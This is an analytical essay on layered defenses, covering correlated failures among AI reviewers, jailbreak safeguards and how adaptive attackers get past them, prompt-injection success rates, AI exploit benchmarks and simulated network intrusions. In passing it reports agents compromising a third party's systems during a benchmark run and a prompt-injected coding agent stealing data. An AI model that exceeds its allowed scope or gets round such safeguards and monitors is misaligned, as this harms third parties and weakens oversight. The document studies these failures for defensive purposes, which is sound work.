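AI has made such experiments cheap. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), interest in multiple versions was mostly limited to safety-critical systems, partly because each version cost about as much as the first. Now people are using language models to write many versions of the same program. In 2026, two groups, including Nogueira and colleagues, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents. They found substantial joint failure, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*.

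This is not surprising if the models learned from much the same public code. The same paper describes an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors. The paper also proposes testing an AI reviewer by comparing how often it misses flaws in a particular model's code with how often it misses flaws that someone planted independently. If the two rates are equal, the model and the reviewer fail independently. A reviewer that misses the model's own flaws three times as often is a much weaker second layer than its general accuracy suggests.

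Goel and colleagues, whose work the paper also summarizes, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They adjusted for chance agreement, because two models that are nearly always right also agree nearly all the time. They found that errors become more correlated as models become more capable, and argue that this undermines using models to oversee other models. The trend resembles what Knight and Leveson suspected about testing. Improvement may first remove the mistakes peculiar to one model and leave those on problems that are hard for all of them.

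More correlated errors do not have to mean more joint misses. If two layers each miss a fraction $p$ of attacks and their misses have correlation $\rho$, both miss with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

Two mediocre reviewers that each miss 10% of cases, with a correlation of 0.2 between their misses, both miss the same 2.8%. Two better reviewers that each miss 2%, with a correlation of 0.6, both miss the same 1.2%. The better pair is safer, but multiplying its separate miss rates gives 0.04%, which is too low by a factor of 30. The same calculation for the mediocre pair gives 1%, which is too low by a factor of less than three. If AI reviewers continue to improve and their misses continue to become more correlated, multiplying their miss rates could become a less accurate way to estimate how often they fail together.

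Mixing different kinds of checks seems to help. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that two AI judges screening an agent's actions were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while one judge plus a set of fixed rules was equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1. Yang did not test either combination against an attacker who adapted to it.

### Seven safeguards around one model

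Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied safeguards against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model give help that it should refuse. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training:

- a guard model, which is a separate AI model that classifies requests and answers
- two probes that read the protected model's internal activity for signs of harm
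- two filters that look for unusual text
- a standing instruction that encourages refusals
- a method that runs several altered copies of a request and takes a vote.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured three of the senses in which two safeguards can fail together. They tested whether an attacker who tailors the attack to each safeguard can get the same harmful requests past both, whether the same prompt gets past both, and how often an attacker gets through all the safeguards combined.

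For the first measurement, an automated attacker that knew which safeguard it faced tried to get 100 harmful requests past each one separately. The researchers repeated the whole test three times. The attack succeeded on 74% of requests with no safeguard, 65% with the voting method and 3% with the guard model. The experiment detected no effect from any of the other five safeguards.

Ordinary tests would have made some of these safeguards look much better. One probe blocked 89% of harmful requests in their plain form but none of those the attacker had optimized. One text filter blocked every prompt from a different, cruder attack but none from this one.

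In the fifteen pairs of safeguards that leave out the guard model, the correlation between which requests got past each safeguard ran from 0.49 to 0.65. This is not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because some requests were easier for the attacker whichever safeguard was in place. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack several times with no safeguards, two such runs correlated at 0.62 on average. No pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.026, which is well within the noise. Adjusting for how easy each request was removed 71% of the average correlation. Relabeling the most doubtful results by hand did not change the conclusion.

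Difficulty therefore varied much as it does in Eckhardt and Lee's model, but most of the variation came from the protected model and the choice of requests, not from any detectable similarity between safeguards. Some dependence remained after the adjustment, and the experiment could not identify its cause.

When the six safeguards other than the guard model were combined, the attack succeeded on 57% of requests. Multiplying its success rates against each safeguard alone would predict 14%. That prediction is too low because each rate already includes the quarter of requests on which the attack failed against the bare model, so multiplying counts those failures six times. Crediting each safeguard only with its reduction from the bare model's 74%, and treating the reductions as independent, predicts about 64%, so the stack did slightly better than expected. It was weak mainly because most of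 its layers did almost nothing against this attack, and there is little sign that good layers were failing together.

The test with shared prompts points the same way. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all seven safeguards the same 800 attack prompts. Two of the seven blocked none of them, and another two blocked fewer than 4%. The two that blocked nothing failed together on every prompt, but this overlap shows only that neither provided any protection in this test.

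One way to predict a stack's performance without attacking it is to test each safeguard in a separate run and count the requests that got past all of them. For the six-layer stack, this predicted that 47% of requests would get through, ten points below the measured figure. For four pairs of safeguards, the predictions were about seven to nine points too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers, but chance variation between runs probably explains much of it. If two runs with no safeguards each succeeded on 74% of requests and their results correlated at 0.62, both would succeed on only about 67% of requests. Counting overlaps therefore makes even a stack with no safeguards look stronger than it is. Alotaibi and Ahmed are still right that separate measurements are a poor substitute for attacking the whole stack.

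Together, the seven layers also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests that the benchmark pairs with the harmful ones, although no layer alone refused more than 39. The 83 included 23 requests that every layer had accepted when used alone.

Even the guard model was strong against only one of the attackers. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test with an AI model that read the replies and revised its attempts, using about a thirtieth as many tries. This attacker did much worse than the original against the other six safeguards, but it got past the guard model 19% of the time instead of 3%. A company that had tested only with the original attack would have had good reason to rely on the guard model, but would have underestimated its miss rate against the second attacker by a factor of six.

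### Safeguards that rarely fail

Correlations between failures are hard to measure for the safeguards people would most want to rely on, because those safeguards rarely fail. The guard model blocked so much in the original test that its correlations with the other safeguards, between 0.01 and 0.11, carry little information. If a safeguard never fails, its correlation with the others is undefined.

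Alotaibi and Ahmed had the same problem with Llama 2, which refuses more readily. With no safeguards, the attack succeeded on about 15% of requests, and three estimates of the correlation between such runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too widely to serve as a baseline. The seven-layer stack stopped all 300 attempts, but a stack that let through 1% of attempts would have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same. Both models are small and old, so the results may not apply to the safeguards around today's leading systems.

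Suppose two layers each miss 1% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both layers will miss an average of one attack in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 between their misses would raise that to about 11. A tester who tried 300 attacks would most likely see none get past both layers in either case.

Safety engineers knew of this problem long before language models had layered safeguards. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom. According to Littlewood and colleagues, testers need to see about 4,600 simulated emergencies without a failure to be 99% confident that a protection system fails no more than once in 1,000 emergencies, and 46,000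 to be as confident that it fails no more than once in 10,000. The software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England went through a test of that size.

A company could probably run 46,000 automated attacks on its AI safeguards easily. But the reactor test works only if the simulated emergencies resemble the ones the reactor will face. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that an attacker changes the mix of attacks whenever they find something the safeguards share.

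### A hundred attempts at prompt injection

Uneven difficulty can also help the defender, since repeated attempts gain little against a target that resists them all.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which is no longer Anthropic's newest model, succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, the figure after 100 attempts would be

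$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%.$$

Differences in how vulnerable the targets are could explain the gap. For example, suppose 7% of the test scenarios are vulnerable, with a 1.4% chance of success per attempt, and the other 93% resist every attempt. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%, but 100 attempts at each scenario produce at least one success in only 5.3% of them. Eckhardt and Lee's result follows from the same kind of variation. When difficulty varies, several layers are more likely to miss the same attack, just as several attempts are more likely to fail against the same target.

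Whether this explanation is right makes a large difference to the predicted success rate. In the example, another 100 attempts would raise the rate from 5.3% to 6.6%, and no number of attempts would take it past 7%. If the attempts were independent, the rate would reach 18% after 200 attempts in total and keep rising.

The gap could also come from rounding. "Roughly 0.1%" might mean anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, and at those rates the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be between 5% and 14%. A true rate of 0.055% would give a result between 5% and 6% even if the attempts were independent. It also matters whether testers count 100 attempts at one scenario or 100 attempts spread over many.

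Adapting may still help despite the gap. An attacker who learns from failures may well do better per attempt than one who tries once, but differences between targets could hide the improvement. The figures don't measure whether separate layers fail independently, because they describe many attempts on one model rather than one attempt on many layers.

They do show that the success rate of a single attempt is a poor measure of risk when attempts are easy to repeat. Someone who tries 100 times is 50 or 60 times as likely to succeed as someone who tries once.

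Averages can also hide how reliable a single good attack is. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving the company's coding agent a malicious prompt, and the agent stole data in 24 of 25 runs. This rate is not comparable with the benchmark's because the tests were different. Anthropic's model-level defenses depend on what the user intends, and the defenses had nothing unusual to detect because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that the only defense that works in such a case is to restrict which files the agent can reach and where it can send data, because those limits apply whatever the user intends or the model does.

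## Exploit tests with defenses switched on and off

Researchers can test software mitigations more directly than the safeguards around a language model. They build a program without the mitigations, let an AI agent attack it, then restore the mitigations and run the agent again. The difference between the two results is a rough measure of how much the mitigations hinder that agent.

The newest test of this kind, *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November and has 100 tasks built from real flaws in 53 open-source projects. The agent received compiled copies of a flawed program and its repaired version, without source code, and had to work out what the repair had changed. It then had to break into a running copy of the flawed program and read a secret value. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 triggered the flaw in 88 tasks and produced a working exploit in 20, at an average cost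 of $28 per task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 triggered 85 and exploited 6, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 triggered 64 and exploited none. Anthropic saw a similar gap in its own tests of Opus 5, which was better than its predecessor at finding flaws but far behind the company's Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

Wijayadi and colleagues then rebuilt the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited, this time with a standard set of mitigations, and ran the model on them again. It still triggered 15 of the flaws but completed only two exploits.

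The mitigations probably caused only part of that drop. Wijayadi and colleagues warn that it also reflects variation between runs and some technical failures, and their repeated runs suggest that the variation is large. GPT-5.6 attempted 20 of the original tasks three times each. A single run produced an exploit 11.7% of the time, and at least one of two runs did so 20% of the time, which means that both did so 2 × 11.7 − 20 = 3.4% of the time. After one successful run, a second run on the same task therefore had less than a one-in-three chance of success. At that rate, GPT-5.6 would have repeated only about six of its 20 exploits even if nothing had changed. A fall from six to two is still substantial, but it is threefold instead of tenfold. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only seven successful runs.

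One of the failed attacks had to get past a canary, a secret value that a program keeps in memory and checks to detect overwriting. The program chose a new value for every connection, so the agent could not work it out piece by piece. The two attacks that still worked corrupted data that none of the mitigations protected, so the same gap made every layer fail.

### How ExploitGym works

The largest comparison, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026), covers 898 real flaws that developers had already repaired. Of these, 520 were in ordinary programs, such as video and encryption software; 185 were in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine; and 193 were in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

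For each flaw, the agent received the program's source code, build instructions, a compiled copy, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, but not the fix. It had to turn that input into an attack that ran unauthorized code on a separate target. The target held a newly generated secret that only such code could read.

An attempt counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right value and an AI judge, after reading the record of the attempt, decided that the agent had used the flaw it was given. Wang and colleagues checked two judges against human experts on 58 attempts. One judge agreed with the experts on all 58, and the other agreed on 56.

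Each agent had one attempt of up to two hours at each task. With the mitigations off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 had 38 successes in total. Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable, so these counts do not show how close any model came to the maximum.

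### The same mitigations against different models

Wang and colleagues then switched the mitigations on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved. In ordinary programs, the mitigations were canaries and random placement of the program's contents in memory. The browser engine had random placement and a sandbox that confines damage to the engine's own part of memory. The kernel had random placement and a restriction on which kernel features ordinary users can reach. The table shows how many tasks each model solved again.

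| Model | Ordinary programs | Browser engine | Linux kernel | All tasks | Share still solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 25 of 107 | 17 of 38 | 3 of 12 | 45 of 157 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 of 71 | 3 of 27 | 8 of 22 | 21 of 120 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 38 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 54 | 6% |
| Four other models | 0 of 30 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 38 | 0% |

The mitigations cut the number of successes by a factor of 18 for GPT-5.4, about six for GPT-5.5 and three and a half for Mythos Preview, so they did not stop a fixed share of attacks across models. Mythos Preview solved 45 tasks with the mitigations on, not many fewer than the 54 that GPT-5.4 solved with them off. A defender who had measured these mitigations against GPT-5.4 would have greatly overestimated their value against Mythos Preview.

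The exact order of the models is less certain, since the gap between the top two comes mostly from the browser engine.

On the other tasks, Mythos Preview kept 28 of 119 successes and GPT-5.5 kept 18 of 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview also had slightly different instructions.

Luck may also explain part of the trend. If weaker models succeed less reliably, they will fail more of their solved tasks on a second attempt, even if no mitigation is switched on. ExploitGym's results cannot separate this effect from that of the mitigations because they include only one attempt per task. The stronger models' solved tasks also include harder ones, which they would presumably be more likely to fail with the mitigations on, and this biases the comparison in the opposite direction.

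Rerunning only the solved tasks also makes the totals with mitigations too low. Mythos Preview failed 741 tasks the first time, and it might have solved a few of those on a second attempt, even with the mitigations on.

Wang and colleagues switched the mitigations on together, so the reruns cannot show whether they multiply each other's effects. Testing this would take four sets of runs: one with neither mitigation, one with each alone and one with both. The product rule would predict the result with both mitigations from the other three results. ExploitGym has a separate switch for each mitigation, so someone could run this experiment.

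Newer models have scored higher than all of these. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved 42.4% of ExploitGym, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a revised version of the test that has 869 tasks and limits the model's output instead of its time, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. OpenAI does not say whether the mitigations were on.

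### Time, money and other flaws

A two-hour limit makes it difficult to tell friction, which only slows an attack, from a hard barrier, which stops it. Mythos Preview's successful attempts took 55 minutes on average, so a mitigation that tripled that time would push a typical success past the limit. The attempt would count as a failure, just as it would if the mitigation had made the attack impossible.

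Wang and colleagues also gave two models up to six hours per task. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost all its successes within 30 minutes and then stopped making progress. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, with no clear sign of leveling off. Some of the 112 tasks that Mythos Preview no longer solved with the mitigations on may therefore have needed only more time.

The agents also had advantages that few real attackers have. They could probe the target repeatedly and ask for a clean copy whenever they broke it, and nobody was watching for crashes. In Lohn's terms, they could learn without any risk of detection, and layered defenses help least against attackers of that kind.

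GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, including failures, so running all 898 tasks cost about $31,000, or roughly $260 for each one solved. The same calculation gives about $420 for GPT-5.4. If attempts cost the same with the mitigations on, and only the tasks in the table were solvable, each exploit would cost about $1,500 with GPT-5.5 and $7,600 with GPT-5.4. An exploit would then cost about five times as much with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.5, compared with 1.6 times as much without mitigations. Wang and colleagues give no cost for Mythos Preview.

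The AI companies had disabled their safety filters for these tests. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's default filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward any exploit, and the filters blocked 88% of its attempts before it ran any commands. An attacker using OpenAI's public service would have to get past the filters first, unlike one running a downloaded model on their own computers.

Agents often got in through a flaw other than the one supplied. GPT-5.5 captured the secret value in 210 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 120, and Mythos Preview captured it in 226 but used the intended flaw in 157. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the original. Occasionally it concluded that the original was useless and searched the rest of the program. Any working flaw would serve an attacker, so the official success counts understate how often the agents broke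 in. The results also suggest that a mitigation that makes one flaw unusable may only lead a capable agent to look for another. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's agents later compromised a third party's systems during an ExploitGym run.

### Where agents stop on the way to an exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides an exploit into 16 capabilities, arranged in five successive steps. An agent has to reach the flawed code, trigger the flaw, gain some control inside the browser engine's sandbox, reach memory outside the sandbox and take over the engine. Automatic checks determine which capabilities the agent has demonstrated. The results therefore distinguish an agent that fails at the last layer from one that fails at the first, which a test that counts only complete exploits can't do.

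The test uses 41 flaws in V8, with the engine's normal mitigations on throughout. Unlike in ExploitGym, the agent sees the fix for each flaw. It has 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one action. Lee and Brumley counted the best result from three attempts at each flaw.

GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100%, taking over the engine in all 41 tasks within five attempts. OpenAI warns that the model may have learned about these old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw supplied, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test.

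In May, the sandbox had stopped almost every model. The table shows, for some of the models, how many of the 41 flaws they used to reach each step.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Access outside the sandbox | Took over the engine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
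| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The five models below Mythos Preview gained some control inside the sandbox 54 times but got out only twice. Mythos Preview got out with 21 of 35 flaws. The same layer, configured the same way, therefore stopped 96% of the attacks that reached it from the five other models and 40% of those from Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 did take over the engine once when it ran in OpenAI's own agent software, in an attempt that cost about $18.

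The sandbox was a hard barrier for the weaker models, and more turns would probably not have helped them much. Their failed attempts did not cluster at the 300-turn limit, so Lee and Brumley concluded that the models lacked the necessary reasoning rather than time.

Complexity gave less protection than experts expected. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that he and another exploit developer had privately considered one of Mythos Preview's attack plans and quickly dismissed it as too complex. The model carried it out with no public description of the technique to follow.

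Lee and Brumley write that each step takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, but their figures for Mythos Preview's successful attempts seem closer to adding turns at each step than multiplying them. The model usually had control inside the sandbox by about turn 60 and took over the engine between turns 110 and 200. The last part took the most turns, but far fewer than ten times as many as the rest. The 300-turn limit makes this pattern hard to interpret because it excludes any attempt that would have needed thousands of turns to escape the sandbox.

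The test's feedback lets agents build on earlier work. An agent can submit partial attacks as often as it likes, learn which capabilities each one demonstrates, and keep credit for them while it works on the next. An attacker with a private copy of V8 could check most of these steps too. However, some progress does not carry over because the checks change the memory layout between rounds, and 429 submissions that relied on fixed memory addresses earned no credit for them.

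Mythos Preview's attempts cost an average of $204 each. Three attempts at each of the 41 flaws would cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw that led to a takeover. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each such flaw, so the rewards would be several times the cost of the search if every exploit qualified.

An attacker who takes over V8 must still get through the browser's other layers to take over the computer. In a separate test on a complete browser, Astra needed 29 hours to break a build that turned out to lack some mitigations, and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. Those mitigations increased the time by less than half, although Astra could build on what it had learned from the first attack.

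Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports more mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On real software and hardware, Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% on the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

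## Tests on simulated company networks

Someone who wants a company's most valuable data usually has to get through many systems in turn, whereas an agent in an exploit test has only one program to break. Researchers study these multi-step attacks on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practicing attack and defense. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has experts build ranges in which each step of an attack opens the way to the next. Researchers can therefore see how many layers an agent gets through and whether it can keep going for hours without losing track of what it has learned.

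### Thirty-two steps in a row

The AI Security Institute's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten runs. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part that resembles an ordinary office network, so the result provides little evidence about how well it can attack industrial equipment.

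A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The difference between three and six successes in ten could easily be luck, but later models did better still. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes a comparison in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the whole sequence.

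### Why completion rates jump

If an agent completes each step with probability $r$ and one failure ends the attack, it completes all 32 steps with probability $r^{32}$. This is the product rule applied to the attacker, and it means that small changes in $r$ greatly change the result. The table also shows the result if the agent can try each step a second time with the same chance of success.

| Chance of success per try | All 32 steps, one try each | All 32 steps, up to two tries each |
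|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 1 in 90,000 | 5% |
| 80% | 1 in 1,300 | 27% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

Raising an agent's success rate at each step from 90% to 98% would look like a modest improvement in a test of single steps, but it turns an attack that almost always fails into one that works about half the time. Giving the 90% agent a second try at each step helps even more, because it raises the chance of completing each step to 99%.

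Steady progress can therefore look sudden. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cybersecurity tasks the leading models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert. If the risk of failure is the same for every hour of human work in a task, a model that completes 75-minute tasks 80% of the time would complete a 20-hour attack only 3% of the time. After three doublings, or about 14 months, the success rate for that attack would be 64%.

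The steps of The Last Ones probably vary much more in difficulty than this. Mythos Preview finished three of its ten runs. If every step were equally hard, the other seven would have stopped after about 12 steps on average, but they averaged nearly 18. Ten runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that a few hard steps late in the sequence caused most of the failures. If a model had a 67% chance of passing each of three hard steps and always passed the rest, it would finish 30% of its runs, the same as if it had a 96% chance of passing each of the 32 steps. If it then learned to pass those three steps every time, it would finish every run.

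### What more computing buys

Computing power matters partly because it allows more retries. The AI Security Institute allowed each run on The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, and the institute expected it to do better with more. In later work, the institute found that raising such limits changes how capable models appear, how difficult a task they can solve and how fast the best models seem to improve. If no model has finished a range, the reason may be that no one has yet paid for a long enough run.

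On a range with no defenders, a failed try uses only tokens and time, and the agent keeps the access it has already gained. The total work is then the sum of the work for each step, as it is for Lohn's attacker who learns. An agent with a 90% chance of success per try needs about 36 tries to complete 32 steps, and an agent with a 70% chance needs about 46. Their chances of completing all 32 steps without a failure differ far more, at 3% and one in 90,000.

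In practice, agents sometimes repeat a mistake or lose track of what they are doing, so extra tries help less than these figures suggest. The Decoder points out that the tests cannot show whether a model fails because it lacks the technical skill for a step or because it cannot keep to a plan over a long attack. In the second case, better notes may help much more than extra tokens.

### A network with no planted route

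The experts who built The Last Ones deliberately left a way through it, but they left none in Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers planned it around likely threats and put it through a security review. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

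In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had compromised the network in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come close to completing The Last Ones, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the institute thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

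GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Nearly every run succeeded, so the cost of a run is roughly the cost of a successful attack, unlike in the exploit tests, where most of the money was spent on failures.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Even at that rate, an agent would have to complete each step of a sequence as long as The Last Ones more than 99% of the time, including retries. Zero Energy's individual layers may have blocked single attempts, but they could not stop an agent that could keep trying.

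The way the two Astra models got in may worry defenders more than the success rate. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do on its ranges before. They also found routes that experienced designers and reviewers had missed, and such an oversight can be a common cause of failure. One repair might stop the attack if every run used the same weakness, but defenders would have much more to fix if the runs used different ones.

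Irregular saw a smaller jump between the same two model generations. On its own multi-step scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. The change from never to always on Zero Energy is therefore partly due to the test itself, which was too hard for one model and well within reach of the next.

### Safeguards and the head start

The institute switched off OpenAI's safeguards against helping with hacking, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users, whom it monitors. Such safeguards can be an effective layer of defense, as OpenAI's filters on GPT-5.5 were in ExploitGym, but they do not cover downloaded models. According to The Decoder, the best downloadable models were about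 seven months behind the leading closed models on The Last Ones. The institute cautions that results like these do not predict whether downloadable models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

A setup error also gave the models more access to Zero Energy's internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login details, but they started in much the same position as an intruder who already had a foothold in the network. The runs therefore did not properly test the outer layers. The error matters less for the comparison with earlier ranges, because those also start once the attacker has access to the network. The next version of Zero Energy will have separate tests for attackers who start outside the network and those who start inside.

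Zero Energy differs from a real company in ways that could make an attack easier or harder. It is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. An agent is therefore less likely to get lost, but it also has fewer ways in and no users to trick.

### Why missing defenders matter most

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no team was watching or responding. The earlier ranges had neither a team nor defensive tools, and the agents faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The lack of a response probably matters more than the setup error, because it weakened every layer that works by delaying an attacker, while the error removed only some outer layers.

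Lohn's formula for delay gives a rough idea of how a security team's response could change these results. Suppose the team takes a day, on average, to detect and remove an intruder. A 15.4-hour run would finish before the team removed the intruder about 53% of the time, and a 42.6-hour run about 17% of the time. The newer model's speed would thus make it about three times as likely to succeed as the older one, even though both succeeded every time on the undefended range. If the team took only two hours on average, the 15.4-hour run would finish first about once in 2,200 attempts.

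These figures are based on the assumption that an intruder is equally visible throughout. A model that knew someone was watching would probably work more slowly and avoid noisy methods. Irregular's shorter challenges include some on evading detection, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges in that set at least once. This doesn't show that it could stay hidden through a whole attack, but a company should not assume that an agent like this would set off every alarm.

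Alarms also make retries less useful to an attacker. An agent that has a 70% chance of success per try and can repeat a failed step as often as it likes will always finish the 32 steps eventually if nobody is watching. If the defender notices 5% of its failed tries, and each time removes the agent and repairs what it has broken, the agent's chance of finishing in one campaign is about 51%. If the defender notices 20%, the chance is 7%. If the defender notices every failure, the chance is one in 90,000, the same as with no retries.

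### Ranges where someone fights back

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by running AI attackers on several simulated networks, first alone and then against AI defenders that could strengthen the machines, watch for intrusions and respond. The attackers' success rates ranged from 41% to 100% without defenders, depending on the network, and from 0% to 55% with them.

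On two simulated networks, one with six machines and one with 30, the best way of deploying the defenders cut the attacker's success rate from 100% to zero. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines when unopposed and none against a defender. The defender was less effective on a simulated business network, where it slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced compromised machines by 45%.

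The most useful result on delay came when Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues replaced the business network's defender, Claude Opus 4.6, with a much smaller model. The smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster and removed malicious software that Opus 4.6 had left in place. In Lohn's terms, though, this was detection without full repair, because the model did not change the stolen passwords and locked itself out of the systems it was protecting. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

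The successes are harder to interpret because the defenders also strengthened the machines, in some cases finishing their initial changes within a few minutes. Some of the improvement may have come from better barriers rather than from catching the attacker. The tests on the six- and 30-machine networks also lasted only 60 minutes, so a defender that only slowed the attacker could appear to have stopped it. The business and military scenarios had no such limit. Three of the authors work for the company that supplied those scenarios and sells such exercises.

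Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect ranges with AI defenders to stay difficult as models improve, because attackers and defenders can use the same advances. Their results suggest that a model's skill at attack does not always match its skill at defense. On the ranges with the 60-minute limit, the small model reached no targets as an attacker but protected targets as well as Opus 4.6 did. This is encouraging for companies that want to run a cheap defender on their own computers, but it also means that a model could improve more at attack than at defense. The attackers in these tests came from the generation before GPT-6 Astra, which has not yet faced a defender on Zero Energy.

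## Exploit chains in real software and what they cost

An attacker who uses a malicious web page to take over a phone has to get past several layers of defense. The browser runs the page's code in a sandbox, the operating system restricts the browser, and each has its own mitigations. A flaw in the browser's engine usually gives the attacker control of a process that cannot read the owner's files. The attacker then needs a second flaw to leave the sandbox, often a third to take over the kernel, and perhaps another to keep control after the phone restarts.

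Even an attacker who already has an account on a machine often needs to chain several flaws to exploit its kernel. Carlini and colleagues explain that one flaw often permits only one forbidden action, such as reading the kernel's memory or writing to it. Address randomization places memory contents at random locations, so an attacker who can only write to memory needs a second flaw that reveals those locations.

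### Exploit prices before AI search

Before AI agents could build exploit chains, exploit prices were the closest thing to a public record of what layers cost attackers. Brokers buy working exploits from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments, and some publish what they will pay. Zerodium offered $1 million in 2015 for a remote iPhone takeover and $2 million in 2019 for one that needed no action from the owner. A rival, Crowdfense, offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024. Apple, which pays for flaws so it can fix them, raised its top reward from $200,000 in 2016 to $1 million in 2019 and $2 million in 2025, before bonuses. Phone makers added many protections over the same years, so the rise in prices fits the view that layers make attacks more expensive.

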